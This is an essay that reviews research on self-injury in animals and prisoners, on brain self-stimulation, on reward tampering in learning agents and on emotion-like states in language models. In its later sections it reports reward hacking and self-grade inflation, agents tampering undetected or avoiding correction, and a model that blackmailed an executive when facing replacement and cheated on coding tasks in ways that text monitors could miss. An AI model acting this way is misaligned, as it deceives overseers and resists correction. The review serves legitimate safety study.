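In the 1960s Harry Harlow's group and others found that monkeys raised in isolation rocked back and forth, feared new objects and reacted unpredictably to small changes. Some captive monkeys also bite their own arms and legs. These monkeys produce the painful event themselves, which the dogs did not do.

Novak and Meyer (2021), in *A Rhesus Monkey Model of Non-suicidal Self-Injury*, review several decades of work on this behaviour. Early surveys at three research centres found wounds from self-biting in 11% to 15% of monkeys, and changes in how the centres keep their animals have since reduced the figure to between 1% and 5%. Most bites do little damage. *Euthanasia of a macaque with self-injurious behavior in a visual neuroscience laboratory* (2026) cites a survey of 362 macaques in which 25% bit themselves but only 11% had ever had a wound that a vet could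 detect, with a median of two such wounds in their lives.

The main risk factor is separation from the mother at birth, followed by rearing in a nursery. Among the monkeys that developed the behaviour in one study, nursery-reared animals outnumbered mother-reared ones by 14 to 1, but we would need to know how many of each the centre had to work out the risk. Most nursery-reared monkeys never injure themselves. Mother-reared monkeys can develop the habit too, especially if staff remove them from their group while they are young. In adults, the odds rise with time spent in single cages and the number of veterinary procedures.

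There are two main accounts of what a monkey gains from biting itself. One is that biting provides stimulation in a bare cage, as the shocks may have done for bored students. A companion reduced biting in some monkeys that had lived alone, but toys, puzzle feeders and play cages made no difference to how often monkeys bit themselves. This counts against the idea that monkeys bite themselves simply because they need something to do, though they may still do it because they need company.

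The other account is that biting relieves tension. In ten monkeys, heart rate was high just before a bout of biting and returned to normal soon afterwards. This is suggestive, but a raised heart rate usually falls whatever the animal does. To show that biting helps, the researchers would need to compare these bouts with times when the same monkeys were equally agitated and did not bite. The effects of diazepam, a drug that reduces anxiety, also fit this account poorly. Of eight monkeys that received it, four wounded themselves less and four got worse.

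*A Study of Spontaneous Self-Injurious Behavior and Neuroimaging in Rhesus Macaques* (2025) used video of ten macaques to examine what they did before and after biting themselves. The animals were mostly quiet, then bit themselves in a cluster of episodes lasting about 1.5 seconds each, and then were mostly quiet again. The researchers take this as a sign of both relief and sensation seeking. However, a monkey could produce this pattern whether it bit itself for stimulation or to calm down.

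Stress hormones may help to explain which monkeys become vulnerable to self-injury. Monkeys that injure themselves release unusually little cortisol in response to a brief stress such as capture, yet their hair contains more of it than normal, a sign of long-term stress. The weak response already appears in nursery-reared infants, before the age at which self-biting usually starts, so the biting is unlikely to have caused it. These findings don't show why a stressed monkey bites itself, which could be for stimulation, for relief or for another reason. Staff accidentally encouraged the habit in one baboon by paying more attention to it when it hurt itself.

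The most direct evidence that biting brings some reward comes from naltrexone, a drug that blocks the body's own opioids. It reduced self-injury during treatment, and the benefit was still present 110 to 200 days after treatment ended. Novak and Meyer suggest that biting normally releases opioids, and that the monkeys stopped once it no longer felt rewarding. If so, the monkeys were seeking the opioids and not the pain. But they might instead have stopped because the drug made each bite hurt more.

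### Self-harm in solitary confinement

People can say why they hurt themselves, although their reasons may be incomplete. *Risk factors for self-harm in prison* (2020) reports that 5–6% of men and 20–24% of women in prison harm themselves each year, compared with less than 1% of adults outside. *Solitary Confinement and Risk of Self-Harm Among Jail Inmates* (Kaba, Lewis and colleagues, 2014), which Havermans and colleagues cited in their discussion of boredom, covers nearly 245,000 stays in New York City's jails. Stays that included any solitary confinement made up 7.3% of the total but accounted for 53.3% of the acts of self-harm. After adjusting for age, ethnicity, length of stay and serious mental illness, the odds of self-harm were 6.9 times as high for people who had been in solitary as for those who had not.

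Many of these acts of self-harm happened outside solitary, so monotony there could explain only some of them. Kaba and colleagues plotted people's first acts of self-harm against the date they first entered solitary, and found a peak shortly before entry, when the monotony of the cell could not yet have affected them. Many inmates told staff that they harmed themselves to avoid solitary or to get out of it. This could work, because the jails could move people who harmed themselves to a therapeutic unit.

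It is less clear whether the risk was higher inside solitary or outside it, because Kaba and colleagues contradict themselves. Their table of rates gives these figures for first acts of self-harm:

| Days counted | Acts per 1,000 days | Compared with people never in solitary |
|---|---|---|
| People never in solitary | 0.053 | 1 |
| People sent to solitary, on days outside it | 0.112 | 2.1 times |
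| People sent to solitary, on days inside it | 0.35 | 6.6 times |

The paper's text gives the last two multiples the other way round. The table is more plausible, because it implies that people sent to solitary spent an average of about 51 days there and 177 days elsewhere in the jail, whereas the text would require the reverse. Either way, the risk was raised both on days in solitary and on days elsewhere, so the conditions inside the cell cannot be the whole explanation.

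The peak before entry does not prove that people were trying to escape, either, because the same crisis could lead someone to break a rule and harm themselves in the same week. Kaba and colleagues could not rule this out because they had no data on rule violations or on self-harm during earlier stays. Still, the inmates' own accounts make escape a likely motive for some.

Like the robot that chose the pit, someone can hurt themselves to escape without liking pain, and their distress can be real. *Window dressing*, a study of reforms in Washington State's prisons, criticises staff who dismiss self-harm in solitary as "manipulation". Kaba and colleagues consider it difficult or impossible to distinguish purely manipulative acts from those driven by a real wish for serious harm. Self-harm may also fail as an escape, because some people face new charges for breaking rules and spend longer in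 solitary.

Prisoners describe other motives. In *Exploring the life stories of young adult men in prison* (2026), some said they had harmed themselves because staff ignored polite requests, and others said they had done it in private to cope with overwhelming emotion. A transfer would remove the reason for prisoners who injured themselves to escape a place, but those who were trying to cope with emotion might continue.

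The best way to measure the escape motive would be to let people leave solitary without having to hurt themselves. New York came close to this in 2015, when it banned solitary confinement for adolescents in its jails. Silverman, Solimo and colleagues (2022), in *Assessing the Association of Solitary Confinement Ban With Adolescent Self-Harm*, found that the share of adolescent stays with any self-harm fell by about a fifth, from 4.2% to 3.4%. Other changes in the jails may have contributed to the drop. The ban also removed both the threat of solitary and the conditions inside it, so the drop does not show which of them mattered.

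Solitary confinement involves much more than a lack of stimulation. Cloud, Williams and colleagues (2023), in *Self-injury and the embodiment of solitary confinement among adult men*, studied 517 men who had been in solitary in Louisiana's prisons. They describe solitary as monotonous at some times and full of jarring noise and foul smells at others, and they argue that research on isolation alone overlooks violence by staff and the denial of basic needs. Stephenson, Harris and colleagues (2025), in *Environmental risk factors for self-harm during imprisonment*, caution that there is little high-quality evidence on how solitary affects self-harm. These studies therefore provide little evidence about the effects of sensory deprivation itself.

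### A learner released from a poor environment

Part of what may have happened to the dogs can be stated for a machine as well. Suppose a robot has a damage sensor whose reading, x, is 1 when something is hurting it and 0 otherwise. It estimates the value of staying where it is as w·x, where w is a weight that it has to learn. Moving away takes effort and is worth −1. After each step the robot corrects the weight:

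new w = w + α·error·x,

where α sets how fast it learns.

If the robot trains in a padded room, x is always 0, so the correction is also 0 and w keeps its initial value. A larger penalty for damage would not change this, because the robot never receives the penalty. If w started at 0, the robot leaves the room with a working sensor that does not affect its choices.

Suppose the robot touches a hot pipe, and each step of contact gives a reward of −4. The first time, it stays put because it values staying at 0 and moving away at −1. With α = 0.5, the burn changes w to −2, and from then on the robot moves away. But if the designer switched off learning when training ended, the robot will stay against the pipe every time. If w had started at +0.5, the robot would prefer contact to no contact until the first burn corrected w, and an observer could easily think it wanted to be damaged.

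The robot learns less about its damage sensor when it is burned in a room full of new things. If nine other unfamiliar inputs are active at the time, and the robot spreads the correction equally over all ten, the weight on the damage sensor falls only to −0.2. The robot will then avoid that room, but it will not move away if it touches a hot pipe somewhere else. This resembles the confusion hypothesis only in part, since Melzack's dogs did not learn to avoid the room either, and high arousal has no obvious counterpart in this robot.

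After training in a poor environment, the robot's first response to damage therefore depends on the starting value of w. A designer can set that value below −1, which works like a reflex, or let the robot have some mild collisions before release, preferably in a room where little else is new.

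## Agents that stimulate their own reward channel: wireheading

Wireheading is a kind of reward hacking in which an agent acts on its own reward channel instead of the things its designer wanted reward to track. A robot may ignore damage because it never learned what its damage sensor's readings mean, but a more capable robot could wirehead by deliberately disconnecting the sensor or setting its own reward so high that damage made no difference. The word comes from 1950s experiments in which rats pressed a pedal to send electric current into their own brains. Some of those rats also crossed an electrified floor to get more current.

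### Rats that stimulated their own brains

According to the National Academy of Sciences' *James Olds* (1999), Olds used a hand-held button to send quarter-second bursts of current into the brain of a rat walking around an open area, and noticed that the rat kept going back to the place where it had received the last burst. *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area* (Olds and Milner, 1954) reported that current in the septal area and other regions could act as a reward.

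*Self-Stimulation of the Brain* (Olds, 1958) describes the standard test. Each press of a pedal gave the rat up to half a second of current and nothing else. When the pedal delivered no current, rats pressed it about 25 times in the first hour, because it lay in front of the only opening in the box, and about five times an hour or less after that. With an electrode in a rewarding place, they pressed it at least 200 times an hour, and up to 7,000 at the best sites. In an early sample of 76 electrodes, 36 made rats stimulate themselves repeatedly and 11 made them avoid the current.

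Olds wondered whether the rats pressed out of a compulsion caused by sitting in a small box, so he put the pedal at the end of a maze. Over four days, the average time for the first run of the day fell from more than 100 seconds to about 50, then 30, then 12. The rats had received no current since the day before, so they were running towards stimulation they remembered.

To measure how much pain the rats would tolerate, Olds let them stimulate themselves three times at one lever, then made them cross an electrified grid to reach another. He raised the foot shock until they stopped crossing. Well-fed rats endured far more painful shocks to stimulate themselves than rats that had gone 24 hours without food endured for a meal. The self-stimulating rats meet the three conditions for seeking a negative stimulus, but they were almost certainly just tolerating the shock, since a harmless grid would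 have led to the same lever.

Rats could also keep seeking the stimulation for longer than an ordinary appetite would last. One rat with an electrode in the hypothalamus pressed more than 2,000 times an hour for 26 hours, slept, then resumed at the same rate. *The Convergence Model of Brain Reward Circuitry* describes rats that press for a day or more until they drop from exhaustion. In 1965 Routtenberg and Lindy found that rats could neglect food for the stimulation. But the effect depended heavily on where the electrode was. A rat with an electrode in the septal area pressed 1,000 times a day whether the stimulation was available for one hour or all 24.

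### Why the current is not simply pleasure

Gardner (1966), in *Individual Differences in the Effects of Septal Stimulation on Escape Behaviour*, reviews experiments in which animals turned on an electric current to the brain and also turned it off, which they should have no reason to do if it gave pure pleasure. W. W. Roberts tested 14 points in the hypothalamus of cats. When each press of a bar brought half a second of current, nine animals pressed more than usual and five pressed less. When the current stayed on, all 14 learned to escape it, but none learned to avoid it by acting before it started. In 1958 Bower and Miller found rats that also learned to escape the current but not to avoid it.

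Their explanation was that the current is pleasant at first and becomes unpleasant if it lasts. Suppose it gives a reward of 4 per second at the start, and this rate falls by 2 every second. After t seconds the total is

4t − t².

An agent that controls the switch should turn the current on and then off after 2 seconds, for a total of 4. If it cannot turn the current off, the total falls to 0 after 4 seconds and to −60 after 10. An agent that can turn the current off quickly can therefore reasonably start it and then escape from it, because only the first 2 seconds add to the total.

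Bower and Miller thought instead that their rats failed to avoid the current because the unpleasant part came too late for them to learn from it. They tested this by following a brief burst of brain stimulation with a foot shock. Rats learned to avoid the burst when the shock built up over one second, but not when it built up over three.

Elliot Valenstein pointed out that the current makes animals move, which may throw them off the bar, so a short burst doesn't always mean that the current has turned unpleasant. Rats that had to hold a bar down kept the current on for about a second, while rats with separate bars for turning it on and off left it running for ten seconds or more. This objection applies to tests where the rat holds a bar and is less of a problem for the maze experiments.

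The timing of the current matters too. When Olds let rats stimulate themselves freely in a later experiment, they took a burst about every two seconds. When bursts of the same length and strength arrived automatically every second, the rats pressed a bar to stop them. In 1969 Steiner and colleagues played rats a recording of their own earlier stimulation, and the rats escaped from it. A rat that presses for itself can wait until it is ready for the next burst, which it can't do during a recording.

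The effect of stimulating a cat's brain could even depend on where the cat was. Gardner describes cats that had learned to jump from an electrified floor onto a safe platform. If they were on the floor when they received current in the thalamus, they jumped up as if to escape a shock. If they were already on the platform, the same current made them lie down and purr.

These results limit the comparison with machines. A reward of +1 has the same effect on a simple reinforcement learner wherever the learner is, and whether the learner or an experimenter caused it. Brain stimulation evidently does something more complicated than adding a number to the animal's reward.

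### Patients with a button

A few patients have stimulated their own brains and could describe how it felt. In the early 1960s the psychiatrist Robert Heath described two of them in *Electrical Self-Stimulation of the Brain in Man*. He concluded that patients will stimulate some regions at a high rate for reasons other than pleasure.

One man with narcolepsy, which causes attacks of sleep, had a set of buttons and a counter that recorded his presses for 17 weeks. HedWeb's *Toward a Psychocivilized Society* reports that his favourite button made him feel as if he were approaching an orgasm, but he never reached it and often felt impatient and anxious. The button also greatly relieved his narcolepsy. The number of presses doesn't show whether he pressed for the pleasure, to reach orgasm or to stay awake.

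Heath's best-known patient, B-19, is weaker evidence. Scientific American's *Bizarre brain implant experiment sought to cure homosexuality* describes how he began obsessively stimulating his septal area. He was in police custody when he agreed to join the study, which tried to change his sexual orientation. That situation, as well as the electrode, may have influenced his behaviour.

*Compulsive thalamic self-stimulation* (Portenoy, Jarden and colleagues, 1986) describes the clearest case of harm. Doctors had put an electrode in a 48-year-old woman's thalamus to treat chronic pain, and she found that it also produced erotic sensations. At her worst she stimulated herself all day and neglected her family and her hygiene. She carried on despite heart rhythm disturbances, and the finger she used to turn the dial developed a chronic ulcer. She sometimes begged for help limiting her access to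 the stimulator, but each time she soon demanded it back. Later she had frequent anxiety attacks and became almost completely inactive. Mind Hacks' *Erotic self-stimulation and brain implants* (2008) quotes the report at length.

The ulcer was a side effect she did not seek, since she would presumably have stimulated herself just as much with a softer dial. Her requests for help suggest that she felt compelled to use the stimulator against her own judgement, much as people can feel compelled to take a drug they want more than they like. But she may still have enjoyed the sensations while regretting what they did to her life, and she may also have had more pain without the stimulator. Portenoy and his co-workers conclude that deep brain stimulation can be addictive, which seems right for this patient, but one case cannot show how common that is.

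### What an agent can tamper with

For machines, we can say exactly where the tampering happens. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes between changing the reward function, the rule that turns information about the world into a number, and changing the information that goes into that rule. An agent could silence a pain signal either way, by setting the penalty for damage to 0 or by disconnecting a damage sensor.

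Take a robot that receives +1 at every step for each can its camera shows in a bin, and −4 while its damage sensor is active. The bin is empty and the robot's arm is against a hot pipe:

| What the robot does | Reward per step | Is the arm still burning? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −4 | Yes |
| Rewrites the rule to give +10 in every situation | +10 | Yes |
| Holds a photograph of ten cans in front of the camera | +6 | Yes |
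| Disconnects the damage sensor | 0 | Yes |
| Moves its arm and fetches one can | +1 | No |

The first four robots all appear indifferent to the burn, but only the first still receives the penalty for it with nothing to offset it. The robot that disconnects its sensor may be the hardest to detect. It has removed a penalty without gaining a new source of reward, so it still has a reason to fetch cans and may appear to work normally until its arm fails.

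Wireheading is narrower than reward hacking. Africa and Ting (2026), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, limit it to interference with the measurement of reward. The bicycle that rode in circles exploited a badly chosen reward, but the measurement worked as its designers had specified. The distinction is not always clear. Africa and Ting count as ordinary reward hacking a robotic gripper that learned to hover between a camera and an object so that it seemed to be holding the object, but one could equally say that the gripper tampered with the camera's view. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that whether an agent has tampered with a reward function depends on which part of the environment we treat as that function.

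### Would a capable agent wirehead?

The argument that it would has four premises:

1. The agent chooses whatever it expects to bring the most reward.
2. Some action available to it changes its reward channel.
3. That action brings more reward than doing the task.
4. The agent is capable enough to find this out.

The agent will therefore tamper with its reward function. Everitt and colleagues give the example of an agent that pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area on a small grid. The user wants only diamonds there, but the initial reward function mistakenly rewards rocks. Visiting the user corrects the mistake. The agent can also step on two other squares, one that switches the reward for rocks between −1 and +1 and one that does the same for diamonds. To collect the most reward, it sets both to +1 and pushes all the rocks and diamonds into the goal area. With one diamond and two rocks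 there, it receives 3 at every step, while the user would value the result at −1. The agent keeps pushing objects after it has tampered, so wireheading doesn't always replace other activity, as it does in a rat that keeps pressing a pedal to stimulate its brain.

Africa and Ting prove an extreme version. In their model, tampering is always available and always gives the maximum reward of 1, while honest work gives at most some smaller amount. If that amount is 0.8 and the discount factor γ is 0.9, tampering forever returns 10. Working for one step and then tampering forever returns at most 0.8 + 9 = 9.8, so the agent should start tampering at once.

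The proof does not cover tampering that has consequences. If each step of tampering carried a 10% risk that someone would switch the agent off for good, tampering forever would return 1/(1 − 0.9·0.9), or about 5.3, while honest work at 0.8 per step would return 8. An agent that looks ahead would have a reason to work, but also a reason to look for ways to tamper undetected.

The weakest premise is that the agent chooses actions in order to get reward. Everitt and colleagues make this true by definition, since they define an "RL agent" as any agent that optimises its reward signal. But a program can be trained with reward without becoming such an agent. Reward changes the program by strengthening the actions that led to it, so a program that was rewarded for moving diamonds may end up choosing whatever moves diamonds. If it never tampered with its reward signal during training, no reward has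 strengthened tampering. It could even work out that pressing a switch would raise its reward and still not press it, just as a person can refuse a drug they know would feel wonderful.

A designer can try to build this in by having the agent use its present reward function to evaluate possible futures, a proposal by Jürgen Schmidhuber that Everitt and colleagues discuss. The agent then gains nothing directly from a future in which the function gives higher numbers. However, an agent that plans for its own later choices may try to protect its present function. In the grid, such an agent avoids the user and keeps collecting rocks. A version that ignores how changes to the function would affect its later choices visits the user as it should and collects diamonds.

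The reply about training applies only to tampering that the agent would have to foresee. Olds's rats first stepped on the pedal by chance, with no understanding of reward, and after two or three presses they were pressing it once or twice a second. An artificial agent that tampers with its reward by accident while still learning could pick up the habit in the same way, whatever it was choosing before.

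### A reset button for needs

Most experiments on wireheading use rewards that make the exploit worthwhile. Metoyer cites a 2018 study by Behzadan, Yampolskiy and Munir, which worked out when agents playing the video game Snake would develop "addictive" behaviour towards a drug-like reward. In much of this work the exploit earns the most reward, so an agent that uses it has learned successfully. In Metoyer's own experiment, published in November 2026, the agents would have earned more by doing the task than by using the exploit.

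Each agent moved around a small grid where it had to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. It had three needs, which it could relieve by seeing new views, picking something up, and opening or closing a door. Each need ran from 0 to 1, started at 0.5 and grew with every step. The drive was the sum of the squares of the needs, so it started at 3·0.5² = 0.75. The agent received homeostatic reward for changes in drive, plus a reward of up to 1 for reaching the goal.

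One of the agents' seven actions normally did nothing. In some runs, Metoyer made this action reset all three needs to 0. Its first use then gave an immediate reward of 0.75, the most that the cap on homeostatic reward allows. The agents learned with PPO, a common algorithm that makes actions more likely when they turn out better than expected.

With the reset button, 2 of 80 runs solved the task. Without it, 71 of 80 did. In a second task, where the agent had to fetch a ball from behind a locked door, the results were 0 of 20 with the button and 20 of 20 without. One version of the first task shows how the needs and the button contributed:

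| What the agent had | Runs that solved the task |
|---|---|
| Task reward only | 11 of 20 |
| Task reward and needs | 20 of 20 |
| The same, with a free reset button | 1 of 20 |
| The same, with a charge of 0.01 per press | 3 of 20 |
| The same, with a charge of 0.1 per press | 20 of 20 |
| The same, with a charge of 1 per press | 20 of 20 |

Needs helped the agents when acting on the grid was the only way to satisfy them. Agents that could reset their needs directly with a button did worse than agents with no needs. A penalty of 0.1 for pressing the button was enough to get them to learn the task, although more slowly than agents without a button.

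Agents could earn more reward by finishing the task than by giving up. An agent that failed the task could collect at most 0.75, and the trained agents got about 0.7. Metoyer checked 200 layouts of the first task and found that on every one, an agent could get at least 1.46 by pressing the button once or twice and also reaching the goal. The best plan was therefore to tamper and still finish the task, and the agents missed it because of how they learned.

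These agents' choices were close to random, unlike the persistent button pressing of Olds's rats. When needs grew slowly, the agents pressed the button on about 6% to 10% of steps, less than the 14% expected from choosing among seven actions at random. When needs grew faster, they pressed it on 19% to 27% of steps. They picked up the key in most episodes but opened the door in only 14% to 17%.

Most of the agents that failed had not learned the task first, although all but one of the 80 agents reached the goal at some point, typically early in training. Of the 77 that reached it and later failed, only seven had partly learned the task before failing.

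Metoyer suggests that an agent acting almost at random already presses often enough to keep its needs low. It therefore collects nearly all the reward available from keeping them low, while rewards for reaching the goal are rare and have little influence on what it learns. Metoyer did not test this explanation.

A rough calculation supports it. If each need grows by 1/160 per step, then n steps after a press the drive is 3·(n/160)², unless something else relieves it. An agent that acts at random presses about every seven steps, so each press brings relief worth only about 0.006. At a charge of 0.1, it would lose more than 8 points over a full 640-step episode, although the relief from the first press of an episode still exceeds the charge. At a charge of 0.01, the agents pressed about every 23 steps. By then the relief was worth about 0.06, so they could keep pressing and remain comfortable.

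The cap also separates these agents from Olds's rats, because a reset button is useless to an agent with no unmet needs. Well-fed rats pressed the lever thousands of times an hour, so the electrical current probably did not work just by resetting needs such as hunger. An agent that could set its reward to any number would resemble the rats more closely.

### The predictions that failed

Metoyer recorded predictions before running the main experiments and grouped them into 23 hypotheses. The results supported 14, including the prediction that the button would displace the task. The other nine failed. Several of these concern "farming", Metoyer's word for picking up and dropping the key over and over:

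| Prediction | Result |
|---|---|
| At a charge of 0.1, most agents would keep pressing and about 3 of 20 would solve the task | 7 of 20 still pressed at least once per episode, and all 20 solved it |
| At least 20% of agents that found the goal and later failed would have partly learned the task first | 9% had |
| Rescaling the learning signal would make more agents press repeatedly | Every agent counted as a repeated presser with or without rescaling |
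| Needs that refill would speed up learning | Agents took a median of about 312,000 steps to solve the task with refilling needs and 283,000 without refilling |
| Farming would also occur in the second task | It appeared early in training but did not last |
| A formula based on need growth, reward size and the discount factor would predict farming | A lower discount factor should have left at most 2 farmers in 10, but there were 7 |
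| Starting agents near the goal early in training would reduce farming | 10 of 20 farmed, compared with 9 of 20 without the head start |
| Larger rewards for needs would increase farming unless the algorithm rescaled the learning signal | Without rescaling, no agent farmed at any reward size |
| Agents that could earn each reward only once would not farm | The scoring rule classed all 10 as farmers, because it also caught agents that had merely failed to learn |

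The failed predictions show that Metoyer could not reliably predict when agents would exploit their needs, even in a small grid. The choice of charge also looks partly lucky, since Metoyer expected 0.1 to be too low. The failed predictions don't undermine the main comparison, where the difference was huge. However, the experiment used only one learning algorithm, and Metoyer did not test whether the result depends on how randomly that algorithm explores.

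### Language models that grade themselves

Language models face a similar problem if their own judgement of their work determines their reward. Africa and Ting tested this with two fairly small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. The models classified film reviews, did single-digit arithmetic and summarised news articles in one sentence. Africa and Ting trained them under three conditions:

- The model did the task and received an outside score as its reward.
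- The model also graded its own answer, but the grade had no effect on the reward.
- The model graded its own answer and received that grade as its reward.

The last two conditions used the same instructions, so any difference between them should come from the link between grade and reward. On summaries, when Llama's reward was the grade it gave itself, the reward rose to about 0.95, while its outside score was about 0.05. When the reward was the outside score, that score was about 0.20.

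Self-grades for summaries exceeded the outside score by about 0.92 when they determined the reward and by about 0.55 when they did not, so much of the inflation occurred without any incentive. Some of it may come from the scoring method, which measures word overlap with a reference summary. A good summary that uses different words can score low, so a model that grades it highly is not necessarily overconfident. The difference between the two conditions is more informative than either gap alone, and it suggests that control over the reward added roughly 0.37 to the inflation.

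Mistral still got about 75% of its arithmetic right while inflating its grades. Africa and Ting suggest that capable models may treat good work and high grades as two separate sources of reward. That seems doubtful here, because a correct answer earned only the grade the model gave it. Mistral may have just kept the arithmetic ability it already had.

It is also debatable whether the models were tampering. The experimenters used each model's grade of itself as the reward, so a model that always gave itself full marks was doing what its training rewarded. It did not have to discover a hidden channel or break into anything. The experiment is good evidence that models will learn to raise their own reward if training gives them a way to do it, but much weaker evidence that they would look for one.

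Africa and Ting found that separating grades from reward removed much of the inflation. They warn that this may not be enough for a model that understands its situation, because high grades could still influence whether people trust or deploy it, but they did not test such models. Metoyer cites a 2024 study by Denison and colleagues in which language models trained in environments they could game sometimes went on to tamper with their own reward. A model that learns to exploit one kind of reward may therefore go on to tamper with its own reward channel, even if no one has ever rewarded it for doing so.

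## What this implies for building and testing artificial emotional systems

Engineers have built emotional signals into robots and learning programs, and training on human writing has given language models something like them. Some of these signals change what the agent is rewarded for, others change what it attends to, and a few only inform the people watching. What a signal does largely determines which faults it can cause.

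### Robots with needs and reflexes

Lewis and Cañamero (2016), in *Hedonic quality or reward?*, gave a small humanoid robot a need for food and a need for drink. Each deficit ran from 0 to 100 and grew by 0.1 every quarter of a second. A robot that started with deficits of 20 "died" after 3 minutes and 20 seconds unless it found the red and green balls that stood for food and drink. The pull of each ball was

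motivation = deficit + deficit·α·cue,

where the cue is the apparent size of the ball. A simulated pleasure hormone raised α when the robot's situation improved. Suppose the robot has a hunger deficit of 40 and sees food with a cue of 0.5, while its thirst deficit is 50 and no drink is in view. With α = 0.2 the pulls are 44 and 50, so it looks for drink. With α = 1 they are 60 and 50, so it eats.

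Lewis and Cañamero found that pleasure helped the robots survive and adapt, even when it had nothing to do with their needs. Because the hormone changes attention rather than reward, it can't teach a robot to hurt itself for pleasure. But it can make the robot pursue something out of proportion to its needs, somewhat as the laser did with rats. The formula limits this, because food doesn't attract a robot with no hunger deficit.

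Other robots have a pain signal that works as a reflex. City University of Hong Kong's *Prof. YU Xinge's Research Team Develops Neuromorphic Robotic e-skin* (2025) describes an electronic skin that responds to intense or persistent pressure without waiting for the robot's central processor. *Design and Human Evaluation of Tactile Withdrawal Reflexes* (2026) describes a system that converts pressure on a robot arm into a "pain gain" that affects how the arm withdraws. The arm then returns to its earlier position and continues its task. The paper calls this artificial nociception and distinguishes it from subjective pain.

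### Learning programs that infer their own pain

Petrowski and Gašić (2026), in *Exploration Through Introspection*, built agents that estimate whether they are in pain and lose reward accordingly. Each agent lived on a grid of 49 squares and earned +1 for every step it spent on the square with food. At each step:

1. The agent computed its "happiness" from up to three things: the reward, how the reward compared with its expectations, and how it compared with a fixed target.
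2. It treated happiness below 0 as a harmful observation and anything else as harmless.
3. It updated the probability that it was in pain.
4. It subtracted a multiple of that probability from its happiness, and learned from the result.

In the "normal pain" version, the probability changes with what the agent observes. It starts at 0.22, then rises to about 0.70 if the first observation is harmful or falls to about 0.06 if it is harmless. In the "chronic pain" version, harmful observations are equally likely with and without pain, so the agent learns nothing from them. The probability stays near 0.78 whatever the agent observes.

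In the harder task, the food moved every 1,250 steps. The best agents of each kind spent this many of their 5,000 steps on the food, on average:

| What happiness depended on | No pain | Normal pain | Chronic pain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward and expectations | 2,371 | 3,814 | 4,215 |
| Comparison with a target | 4,171 | 4,173 | 4,178 |
| All three | 4,195 | 4,210 | 4,236 |

The chronic-pain agent in the first row did best there, although its total well-being was negative throughout its life. Its momentary well-being rose to about zero only when it was on the food. Petrowski and Gašić compare this to relief-seeking in addiction.

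A simpler explanation is that chronic pain lowered rewards relative to the agent's starting estimates. Petrowski and Gašić note that chronic pain acts much like a constant deduction from reward. If the estimates start at 0, this deduction makes every action the agent has tried look worse than the ones it hasn't, so it explores more. Comparing reward with a high target has the same effect, which would explain why pain added almost nothing in the second row.

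The averages also come from the best settings in a search through 312,130 reward functions, and chronic-pain agents with other settings were among the worst in the first row's category. None of the agents could end its life early, but the best chronic-pain agent in that row would have had a reason to, because pain lowered its reward by about 0.39 per step.

An emotion signal that isn't part of the reward avoids this problem. In *Grounding Insight*, Hilpert, Baraka and Broekens (2026) designed one to show human teachers that a robot which keeps failing may still be learning. The signal is the average size of the last five prediction errors, whether the outcomes were better or worse than expected. If a simulated cleaning robot breaks a vase for −1 when it expected 0, and its other four errors are 0, the signal is 0.2. The signal is only displayed, so the robot gains no reward from it. Adding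 it to the reward would reward the robot for its errors and bring back the noisy TV problem.

### Emotion-like states in language models

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write stories about characters with 171 different emotions, and identified the internal pattern typical of each. They then added these patterns back while the model was working, a method called steering. Steering with the "blissful" pattern while the model read about an activity raised its preference for that activity by 212 points on a chess-style rating scale, and steering with "hostile" lowered it by 303.

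In Anthropic's research summary *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), an early version of the model blackmailed an executive in 22% of test runs where it faced replacement. Steering the model toward "desperate" raised that rate, and steering it toward "calm" lowered it. Steering toward "desperate" also made the model cheat more on impossible coding tasks, sometimes while its writing stayed composed, so a monitor that reads only the text could miss this. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (2026) found similar emotion patterns in two open models.

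These patterns influence behaviour, but they may not represent the model's own emotions. They mostly track whichever emotion is relevant to the next few words, even if it is a fictional character's. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) argues that evidence that an emotion belongs to the system would have to track the system's own history, not just the emotion concepts in human text.

Berg and Kaiser (2026), in *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, tested whether a model acts on a state it has been in. They steered models towards a positive or negative state during passages about one of two meaningless "zones", turned the steering off, and asked which zone the model would choose. In five of seven models, the steering affected the choice even when the visible text was identical. But steering during passages about a visitor called Maya moved the model's choice about as much as steering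 during passages about its own visit, so the model seems to have stored a value for the zone rather than a memory of how it felt there.

Berg and Kaiser also gave one model, OLMo-2-32B, tools to apply or clear the steering. It cleared strong negative steering on about 35% of turns, compared with about 7% for steering in random directions. It gave itself positive steering in 13.5% of conversations, not significantly more than the 10% in which it tried the tool after no steering. This is some evidence that the model escapes negative states, but not that it wireheads.

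### Auditing a small robot

A designer can check a reward scheme for many of these faults on paper. Take a hypothetical robot in a bare room, where monotony carries a penalty of 0.2 per step. Bumping into the wall carries a penalty of 1 but suspends the monotony penalty for ten steps, including the step of the bump. Bumping every ten steps therefore averages a penalty of 1/10 = 0.1 per step, compared with 0.2 for standing still, so the robot should keep bumping into the wall. This is the boredom condition, with b·k = 2 and s = 1.

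The discount factor γ also affects whether the robot bumps. With γ = 0.9, ten steps without monotony are worth 1.30, still more than the penalty for a bump. With γ = 0.8, they are worth 0.89, so the robot stands still. A designer who raises γ to make the robot plan further ahead could therefore cause it to start bumping.

Now suppose a door leads to a cluttered room. There is always something new there, so monotony costs nothing, but the robot hits something by accident about once every 12 steps. With the door open, the original robot explores. Here is the cost per step under three possible repairs:

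| Design | Staying put | Bumping on purpose | Exploring next door |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.083 |
| Bump cost raised to 3 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.25 |
| A window to look out of | 0 | 0.1 | 0.083 |
| Monotony cost cut to 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.083 |

All three repairs stop the deliberate bumping, but they also stop the robot from exploring:

- **A higher bump cost** makes the robot timid. A cost between 2 and 2.4 would stop deliberate bumping and still let it explore, but the designer would have to know the accident rate in advance. A clumsy beginner that hits something every five steps will explore only if a bump costs less than 1.
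- **A window** competes with everything else. A dull job that pays 0.1 per step is worth −0.1 after monotony, so the robot would rather look outside. The view may also become familiar. Once looking at it costs more than 0.1 per step, the wall is the better choice again.
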